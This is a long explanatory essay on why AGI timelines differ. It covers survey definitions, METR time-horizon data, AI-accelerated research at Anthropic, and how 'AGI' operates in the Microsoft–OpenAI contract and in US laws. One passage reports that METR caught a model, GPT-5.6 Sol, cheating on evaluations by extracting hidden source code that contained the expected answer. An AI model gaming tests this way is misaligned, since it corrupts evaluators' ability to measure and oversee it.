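The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting events. In April and May 2026 it asked them about AGI. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a demanding definition. The system must be commercially available and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

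A footnote in the same article instead describes the milestone as outdoing "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best accountant in the world is much harder than beating nine accountants in ten. Someone who took the definition from the footnote would therefore attach the article's date to a harder milestone than the one it was meant for.

The institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. It also asked when this would happen, assuming that it did. The experts' median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

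The median of 2050 assumes that the panel will agree before 2100, and there is a 20% chance that it won't, so reporting the result as "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be misleading. As with Anna's forecast, which assumed that nothing would halt AI research, the overall chance is the conditional chance multiplied by the chance that the condition holds. For 2050, that is 50% times 80%, or 40%.

| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
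|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

By these figures, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, so the *unconditional* median, the year by which the overall chance reaches 50%, is later. It is the year when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, which is halfway between the values for 2050 and 2065, so about 2057.

The calculation is exact for one person but only rough for a panel. Imagine a panel of three people who give these answers.

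| Panelist | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| David | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Emma | 30% | 90% | 27% |

The median answers to the two questions are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median of the three overall chances is 27%. Emma doubts that AGI will ever come but thinks that if it does, it will come soon, and multiplying the medians does not account for how her two answers combine. If the real panel includes many people like her, its unconditional median could be well after 2057. The institute could check this by multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median.

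The question also asks panelists to predict what the panel will say, which may differ from their own view. A panelist might expect AGI in 2045 but expect most of her colleagues not to acknowledge it until 2050. Such questions are easy to misread. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the panel, the institute had to revise its report after readers found an error in how it presented an earlier question of this type.

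Correcting for such differences can move forecasts further apart. The Metaculus date for general AI is November 2030, about 19 years before the panel's conditional median. But the Metaculus question has no condition attached, so the fairer comparison is with the panel's unconditional median, which widens the gap to about 27 years.

### Disagreement that remains when the question is fixed

People also disagree widely when they answer the same question. In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America, although both groups read the same definition.

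Forecasts that use the Metaculus definition of general AI also differ. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a four-month tournament in which, Hadshar reports, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts tried to predict dangers to humanity and persuade each other. According to 80,000 Hours, 33 superforecasters answered a question using the Metaculus definition, and their median forecast was a 25% chance by 2048. Grace and colleagues report that the Metaculus median in 2023 was 2039, which means a 50% chance nine years earlier. Some of this difference may be due to ChatGPT, which came out after the tournament and led many people to shorten their timelines. Metaculus also seems to attract people who are unusually interested in AI.

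Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that, across all the questions the institute had put to its panel, about half of the total variation in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. For example, the panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave this a chance of at least 81%, and another quarter gave it at most 30%, according to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Experts could interpret "substantially" differently, but that would hardly explain such a wide range.

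None of these comparisons shows how much of the disagreement is due to wording. Most differences between published forecasts have several causes. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, using a looser definition of AGI than the institute's. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 23 of them (22.3%) said AGI already exists, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The institute's panel gave only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The looser definition must explain some of this difference. But Cybernews also asked different people, a month after Astra's release, and counted how many chose each answer instead of asking for probabilities.

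*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) points out that a group's average forecast may move only because different people are now forecasting. The Metaculus date for general AI moved almost two years earlier between July and October 2026. Some forecasters may have changed their minds about AI, and others may have joined or left.

### What a better survey would measure

A survey could estimate the effect of wording by giving different definitions to randomly chosen groups and asking everyone how likely general intelligence is to arrive by the same year. Asking for dates works less well because some people answer "never". In 2023, AI Impacts recorded such answers as 100 million years, and a single one would make an average useless.

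Suppose half of the respondents get a loose definition of general intelligence and put the chance of reaching it by 2040 at 60% on average, while the other half get a strict definition and put it at 40%. Within each half, the answers have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so their variance is 20², or 400. Each half's average is 10 points from the overall average, which adds 10², or 100, to the variance. Wording then accounts for 100 of the total variance of 500, or 20%.

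If the two definitions were more similar, the averages might be 52% and 48%. Wording would then account for only 4/404, or about 1%, even though the respondents disagree as much as before. The share due to wording therefore depends on which wordings the survey compares. To measure how much of the public argument is about wording, a survey would have to use the definitions that people in the argument use, such as those of OpenAI, Metaculus, and Hendrycks and colleagues.

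The same method could explain the 69-year gap between tasks and occupations. The survey would independently vary whether the question is about tasks or occupations, whether it tells people to assume no disruption, and whether people first make forecasts for particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. This gives eight versions of the question. In 2023, 2,488 people answered one of the two questions, enough for 311 per version. If the gap nearly disappeared among people who had not made the job forecasts first, those forecasts would be the main cause.

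However, comparing random groups does not show whether people would stand by their answers. To find out, surveyors would have to ask the same person about both tasks and occupations, then point out that a machine able to do every task could do every job. If a researcher then changed one of her dates, she would be admitting a mistake. If she kept both, she would have to explain what a job involves besides its tasks, and other forecasters could dispute her explanation.

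## What keeps forecasts apart once the milestone is fixed

Suppose forecasters all agree to predict when an AI system will be able to complete tasks that take a skilled person a month, or about 167 hours at 2,000 working hours a year. Their dates could still be many years apart, because they disagree about what current systems can do, how fast these systems are improving and what might slow that improvement.

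Much of the argument starts from the *time horizon*, a measure introduced by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however fast the model works.

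### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the chance of success at a task of length t:

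P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when t equals h. β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance is 80%.

A two-hour horizon means a success rate of about 50% across two-hour tasks as a group, not on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to the project, like freelancers, so staff who already know the code would often be faster.

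METR warns that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) reports that the tasks METR used in 2025 took people between one second and 16 hours. Once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, there are few failures left for estimating the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%, so a handful of tasks can change the estimate substantially.

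Models that cheat on tests add to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

### From 16 hours to a month

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. Getting from 16 hours to 167 takes about 3.4 doublings. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though perhaps faster since 2024. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimated a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months.

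Requiring higher reliability increases the number of doublings needed. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was only about 3.1 hours, nearly 5.8 doublings short of a month.

| Starting point | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, 50% success | 14 months | 24 months |
| 3.1 hours, 80% success | 23 months | 40 months |

Counting from spring 2026, the dates run from mid-2027 to the second half of 2029. They all come from the same chart and differ only because forecasters require different levels of reliability and expect different parts of the past trend to continue.

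The starting points are uncertain too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives the 80% horizon as 4 hours, which would cut about a month and a half from the 23 months. The 16-hour figure was a lower bound, and if the true figure was 32 hours, the first row's dates would be four or seven months earlier.

METR has since published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The November update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, along with more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

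Naam also reports Benjamin Todd's estimate that the best models can now do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. A one-month time horizon is about 2.3 doublings above 35 hours, which would take 9 months at the faster rate or 16 at the slower one. But Todd inferred the figure from Anthropic's internal test scores, so it depends on those scores and time horizons continuing to rise together.

### Whether success on tests carries over to messy work

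METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers a program can check, but most jobs involve other people, unclear instructions and results that no program can score. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

Naam thinks the gap between test scores and real work is very large. Using data that OpenAI and Google have published about how their own staff use AI, he estimates that models can handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% success. The OpenAI figure includes his allowance for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. By his calculation, task lengths estimated from test scores are 33 times too long for OpenAI's work and 41 times too long for Google's.

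Part of this gap comes from whose time is measured. Naam notes that an expert in a particular field might need only a tenth of the time that METR's testers took. A month of work for a newcomer could then be two or three days for the project's own staff. So "month-long tasks" still has two meanings, and a tenfold difference between them is more than three doublings. That leaves a factor of about three or four to attribute to messiness.

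If a forecaster starts from 16 minutes and requires a month of an expert's time, the figure must double 9.3 times. That would take 37 months, until late 2029, if it doubles every four months, or until early 2032 if it doubles every seven. Naam would expect still later dates, because he finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend.

His data have a weakness, though, because people choose which tasks to give an AI and may hand over harder ones as models improve. A difficult 16-minute repair counts the same as an easy 16-minute one, so the measured horizon could stay flat while the models got better. OpenAI could check this by giving new models the tasks that older models attempted in June.

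A new benchmark also shows that models are far from doing long professional tasks reliably. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel 2026) tests models in eleven fields, including chip design, finance and law, and the best model scores 12%. Each task has an eight-hour limit, and every model scored zero in law, according to the Turkish technology site Tamindir (*En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*). Safety filters lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in some fields. The low scores are good evidence about today's models but weak evidence about 2028, since scores on a new benchmark can rise within months, as they did on ARC-AGI-3.

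METR tested judgement more directly in its November update. It asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in mathematics and coding but hard when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer was good. In his July interview, Toby Ord gave the example of an AI learning to run a café by trial and error, which might have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés first.

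However, METR found similar exponential trends beyond software, though the horizons were very different. If messy work follows the same trend from a lower starting point, a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 20 months at the faster rate. If its trend is slower, the gap will keep growing. The forecast therefore depends more on the growth rate for messy work than on today's gap, but detailed company data on that rate cover only a few months.

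### Whether AI's help with AI research compounds

AI can speed up the research that produces better AI, which can then speed up research further. People call this *recursive self-improvement* when AI systems take over most or all of the work. Forecasters disagree about how strong this feedback is.

Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August 2026 it said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. It then let four METR researchers investigate at the company for 11 weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on November 5.

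METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its estimate from test scores was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, though METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Its best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

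Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it might help competitors. The test scores also come from Anthropic's own version of a public index, and a company may improve fastest on the tests it uses.

The figures that Anthropic and its staff report are harder still to interpret. In September, Anthropic said that Claude had led 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February, but it used its own models to make these ratings. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive on average. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

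Even if the staff are right, a company whose people are 12 times as productive may progress only twice as fast. A researcher who writes code in minutes may still wait days for an experiment to finish. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, has questioned in a post how much faster research goes when a company produces far more code. In the comments, a reader considered a case where coding takes half of a researcher's time and the rest cannot go faster. However fast the coding gets, she can finish at most twice as many projects.

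Naam thinks much of Anthropic's faster progress came from catching up with rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding is compatible with METR's finding about training, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. However, 80,000 Hours reports that hiring, new data or a single breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted.

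If AI doubles the speed of research but its contribution then stops growing, every later milestone arrives sooner, but progress doesn't keep accelerating. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement must shorten the wait for the next one by more than the growing difficulty of the problems lengthens it. The table shows how long it would take to reach month-long tasks if the first doubling took four months and each later doubling took 10% less time, the same time or 10% more time than the one before.

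| Starting point | 10% less | The same | 10% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours on METR's tasks, 50% success | 12 months | 14 months | 15 months |
| 3.1 hours on METR's tasks, 80% success | 18 months | 23 months | 29 months |
| 16 minutes on OpenAI's own work, 80% success | 25 months | 37 months | 57 months |

Compounding makes a difference of only three months in the first row, because AI is already so close to the milestone, but 32 months in the last. Someone who trusts the tests can expect AI to handle month-long tasks soon without believing in recursive self-improvement, while someone who shares Naam's view of messy work needs to know whether progress will speed up or slow down.

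### Whether the inputs can keep growing

Doublings could take longer if developers run short of computing power, electricity or money. Ord thinks this will probably happen eventually. Companies increased their computing power partly by spending more and partly by using factories that had been making chips for other purposes. Neither can go on indefinitely, and new factories take years to build. The supply of text written by people is also limited, since each year's books and scientific papers add little to what already exists.

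AI companies' revenue has so far grown fast enough to pay for more chips. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing 8 times a year in 2026. At eightfold annual growth, OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue would rise from about a third of one per cent of US output to about 3% after one year, 21% after two, and more than the whole economy after three. The growth rate must therefore fall sharply within three years, unless AI makes the economy much larger.

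Electricity supply also limits how fast computing power can grow. If a company wants ten times as much computing power and its new chips use half as much electricity for the same work, it needs five times as much electricity. Power stations and grid connections can take longer to build than the data centres that use them.

Better methods can partly make up for scarce computing power, and METR's finding that training growth did not cause Anthropic's acceleration suggests that they have. But researchers need computing power to test new methods, so a shortage could slow that progress too.

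These limits matter most to forecasters who expect a long wait. METR looked 12 months ahead, while Ord is thinking about the 2030s, so both could be right. If AI is 14 months from being able to do month-long tasks, it may get there before any of these limits take effect.

### Whether current methods lack something essential

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in April 2026 that AI still lacked continual learning. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* explains that models are not automatically updated with new information. An employee three weeks into a project, by contrast, uses what she learned in the first week. Hassabis also mentioned poor memory, basic reasoning mistakes and inconsistent results.

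Developers may be able to work around some of these problems with notes and other memory features, which helped Astra greatly on ARC-AGI-3. But a month-long project is harder than those short games because a model must also select what is worth recording and detect when an old note is wrong.

Models have become more intelligent in some respects but still have other weaknesses. Reviewing GPT-6.2 Astra in late November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found that it could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what its user wanted (*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). This weakness could mean that current methods do not produce judgement. It could also reflect OpenAI's priorities, since Sam Altman said the company would work on making its next models nicer to use.

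Ord worries that nobody knows how many abilities AI still lacks. Models start out weak on a benchmark and then master it, but they may still need one more kind of ability after that, or ten. He points out that besides proving theorems, mathematicians choose which questions are worth asking and sometimes invent new branches of mathematics, which he had not seen AI do.

Yann LeCun goes further. He does not expect large language models to lead to human-level intelligence, the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. If he is right, a smooth trend in the models' time horizons will stop short of general intelligence, but we can't tell where from the trend alone.

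### What would change the forecasters' minds

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, expects the feedback from AI research to be strong. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a superhuman AI researcher as a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. On November 10, every contributor forecast that such a system would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. In the forecast that Ord discussed in March, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a similar milestone only a 27% chance by 2028.

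METR's report was their main reason for the change. They took it to mean that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast (four-fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Their simpler methods mostly point to the second half of 2027, but extrapolating the speed-up that staff reported gives mid-2028.

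They should move their dates later if Anthropic's next models return to the old rate of improvement, or if the redacted evidence turns out to have another explanation. The same applies if METR's staff still find no AI-designed tests useful in mid-2027, because a superhuman researcher would have to be good at designing them. Mowshowitz agrees that progress is speeding up, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

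Hassabis has repeatedly shortened his forecast for AGI. In December 2025 he said it could be five to ten years away. By May 2026 he suggested 2030 or perhaps earlier, and in October he said two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. He seems to expect researchers to fill the gaps he listed fairly soon. An AI agent that learned a job over several months without retraining would support his forecast. If agents still needed close supervision at the end of 2027, he would have reason to choose a later date.

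Ord's median of 2038 is for transformative AI, a more demanding milestone than month-long tasks. He gave it four months before METR's report on Anthropic, and already accepted that recursive self-improvement might bring the date much closer. Evidence that AI was choosing good research directions, rather than only carrying out experiments faster, should move his median earlier. AI that mastered month-long programming tasks but still could not do open-ended work would support his view that other abilities have yet to be developed. He has said that if scaling has not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, the field may need new ideas.

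For LeCun, the most relevant test is whether a system built around a language model can reliably complete unfamiliar projects. More gold medals in mathematics would not answer his objection. If such systems kept failing at open-ended work despite far more computing power, others would have reason to move towards his view.

### Incentives and track records

AI companies gain investors and attention when people expect rapid progress, and Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public when METR's report came out. Hassabis has acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously. METR depends on the companies for access. OpenAI had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026)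 adds that many of the most alarmed forecasters belong to a small circle of people who know each other.

People who emphasise AI's failures can also have interests. Tamindir reports that the tasks in GDPx came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies, and these firms benefit if models still have a lot to learn. These interests are a reason to look for independent evidence, but they do not show that a forecast is wrong.

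The forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated the speed of AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that progress on measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as their scenario said. They later raised this to about 75%. By November they thought that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

Other forecasters expected too little progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher says that forecasts made a month earlier for the end of 2026 already felt much too conservative. The earlier trend had implied a 50% time horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year, but Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours by spring. Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks most people should prepare for early arrival, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026,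 according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

One result will not show who forecasts best. Suppose one person gives a 60% chance that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027 and another gives 10%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, will be 0.16 and 0.81 if it arrives, and 0.36 and 0.01 if it doesn't. Either person could be well calibrated and still get the worse score, so a fair comparison needs forecasts on many questions with clear answers, including narrower questions that people can grade every few months.

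## What happens when a contract or a law depends on the label

When people cannot agree whether AGI has arrived, forecasters cannot score their predictions. If a contract depends on the answer, the disagreement can also affect who may use a technology and who owes money to whom. Microsoft and OpenAI had such a contract for several years. They revised it more than once, and its terms seem to have stopped depending on AGI altogether in April 2026.

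### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI needed capital but did not want to become a product company, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them (OpenAI, 2019). The plan did not extend to AGI, which OpenAI described in the announcement as "like a tool which combines the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach". OpenAI's charter sets a different standard, based on economically valuable work. In the announcement, OpenAI did not specify which standard applied or who would decide that a system had met it.

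Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and that the licences were meant to pay for building AGI. They excluded AGI itself so that an investor could profit from technology developed along the way without gaining rights over AGI.

The contracts between Microsoft and OpenAI are not public, so the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, pieced together their history from announcements and press reports. In his summary, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

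The $100 billion profit threshold, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise, comes from a December 2024 report in The Information about documents OpenAI gave investors. According to the passage Willison quotes, under a 2023 agreement OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The figure does not appear in the companies' announcements of 2019, 2025 and 2026.

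The threshold makes sense as a financial term, because investors would not lose their rights before OpenAI could pay them in full. But it is a poor measure of intelligence, because a narrow system that designed one extremely profitable drug might meet it. And since the systems only needed the *ability* to generate the money, the two companies could have argued about a profit forecast instead of about AGI.

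Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early, according to Fortune (2025). It is unclear whether the profit threshold limited this power or OpenAI was free to judge for itself if its systems could earn that much.

Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by October 2025, when the two companies signed a new agreement. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would now verify the declaration. Different rights under the agreement would end at different times.

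| What Microsoft had | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and to offering its models to software developers through Microsoft's cloud service | At AGI |
| A share of OpenAI's revenue | When the panel verified AGI |
| Use of OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first |
| Use of OpenAI's models and products | After 2032, with or without AGI |

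The panel protected Microsoft against a hasty declaration but not against a late one, because OpenAI still had to make the declaration. A late one mattered to Microsoft because it had accepted limits on the computing power it could use if it built AGI with OpenAI's technology, and those limits applied until OpenAI declared AGI.

The announcement did not specify who would choose the experts or what they would look for. In a joint statement in February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that "the contractual definition of AGI" had not changed, so a definition existed, but they did not say what it was (OpenAI, 2026). The Decoder points out that Sam Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months before the October agreement.

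Two months after the joint statement, the companies changed the terms again. Microsoft (2026) announced that it would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but that the licence would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would continue to pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison takes the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies.

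The October agreement already contained the 2032 date. The changes in April were that Microsoft gave up exclusivity immediately, without waiting for AGI, and that the revenue share got a fixed end date. The announcement doesn't mention the confidential research methods, so outsiders can't tell whether a declaration of AGI would still affect Microsoft's access to them.

Brockman welcomed people to "the AGI era" five months later. Under the October terms, a formal declaration of AGI could have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and, if the panel agreed, its revenue share. By September 2026, Microsoft had already given up its exclusive rights, and its revenue share no longer depended on what OpenAI had built.

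### Why the clause was hard to use

Vagueness does little harm when people use the term AGI to make plans, as Toby Ord argues, but in a contract each year of vagueness can be worth money. Suppose a company must pay its partner $5 billion a year until it builds AGI, and everyone agrees that its systems are not AGI in 2027 but will be by 2030. The company saves $15 billion if it declares AGI at the start of this period instead of the end, and the partner gains that amount if the declaration comes at the end. Neither has to lie, because each can find a respectable definition that supports the date it prefers.

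An expert panel removes the conflict of interest, but experts still disagree about what counts as general intelligence. Chen and colleagues think current models already have it, so a panel of people who share their view might have verified a declaration in early 2026. A panel chosen by Gary Marcus would probably have refused. Without an agreed test, the companies would have had good reason to fight over who sat on the panel.

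A fixed date is much easier to apply, but it abandons the original reason for excluding AGI. If OpenAI builds a system in 2029 that can do most of the economy's work, Microsoft will still have a licence to use it for three more years. The licence is no longer exclusive, so other companies may also get access, which partly addresses the original concern. Even so, a date is more useful to people who want financial certainty than to those worried about who controls a very powerful system.

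### Official texts that use the words

Several American laws, orders and proposals now refer to AGI or superintelligence. In most of them, very little depends on what the word means.

| Text | Term | What depends on its meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Defence legislation for fiscal year 2026 | "Artificial general intelligence", without a definition | Part of what a committee must study |
| Executive order of September 2026 | "Super Intelligence", for now a synonym for AI | The wording of government documents |
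| White House accord of September 2026 | "Super Intelligence", in the title | Nothing |
| Bill to ban artificial superintelligence | "Artificial superintelligence", with a definition | Whether building a system is a crime, if Congress passes the bill |

The defence legislation in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The committee must prepare policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, including ones that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", and study whether adversaries are pursuing AGI. Whether or not AGI ever arrives, the committee must do this work, meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

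An earlier U.S. Senate bill for a similar committee, *S. 2604* (2025), defined AGI as AI systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The section that Congress enacted defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. This probably makes little difference to the committee, which can study what rival powers are building without deciding what to call it. Its resources matter more, and Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. At the end of June 2026, three months after the deadline, they could find no public sign that the Department of Defense had set it up.

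On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), explains that the order covers the executive branch's letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. For now, the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. An agency could therefore have to use "Super Intelligence" to describe a program that predicts how many people will visit a national park, although most researchers reserve the term for systems that far exceed human ability.

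The order puts no duties on private companies and has no penalties. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Trump wrote in late November that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory (*Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US*, 2026). Even if the chairman does, companies would only have to use the term, regardless of how capable their systems were.

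The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence", which could have larger effects. Arnold & Porter warn that Congress could change which technologies existing laws cover by adopting such a definition. A law might, for example, require agencies to check any AI system they use to decide benefit claims. If Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" in that law with a term for systems that outperform people, agencies might no longer have to check an ordinary benefits program, even if it made serious mistakes.

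On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* apply these promises to companies "training and deploying frontier models", so nobody has to decide whether a model is superintelligent. The accord is voluntary, and according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method.

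*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, so whether someone is imprisoned could depend on how the term is defined. The definition covers AI systems whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

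Most people would call a system that matches human performance AGI, not superintelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) that the bill covers systems that *exceed* human ability, which would leave out systems that only equal it. Under the sponsors' wording, a prosecutor could cite Chen and colleagues as evidence that existing models already break the law. A defence lawyer could answer that GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. They could both be right about the model, because the definition doesn't say which people to compare it with or how broad a "broad range" is.

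The sponsors also propose a new federal agency, advised by a board of experts, that might settle such questions in its rules. According to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the bill's temporary pause on advanced AI would depend on the computing power used in training, which is easier to measure. Both versions of the bill were still in committee after the November elections. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

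### Naming a topic and triggering a duty

A loose term is good enough to name a topic. The United States and China use different names for their dialogue on AI, and they can discuss the same dangers under either name. If the Pentagon's committee studies a system that turns out not to be AGI, it loses some time.

When a term decides who has a right or has committed an offence, people need to be able to find out whether the term applies. That requires a test, someone to apply it, and a way to change it when it stops working. After October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI had someone to apply the term, but they never published a test, if they had one.

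A contract that defines AGI by a test score also needs to specify the software the model uses during the test. Suppose two companies had agreed in spring 2026 that AGI meant scoring 90% on ARC-AGI-3. By September, GPT-6 Astra had passed that mark with software that let it use OpenAI's memory features, but not with the standard software. One company could have said that AGI had arrived and the other that it had not, each citing an official score.

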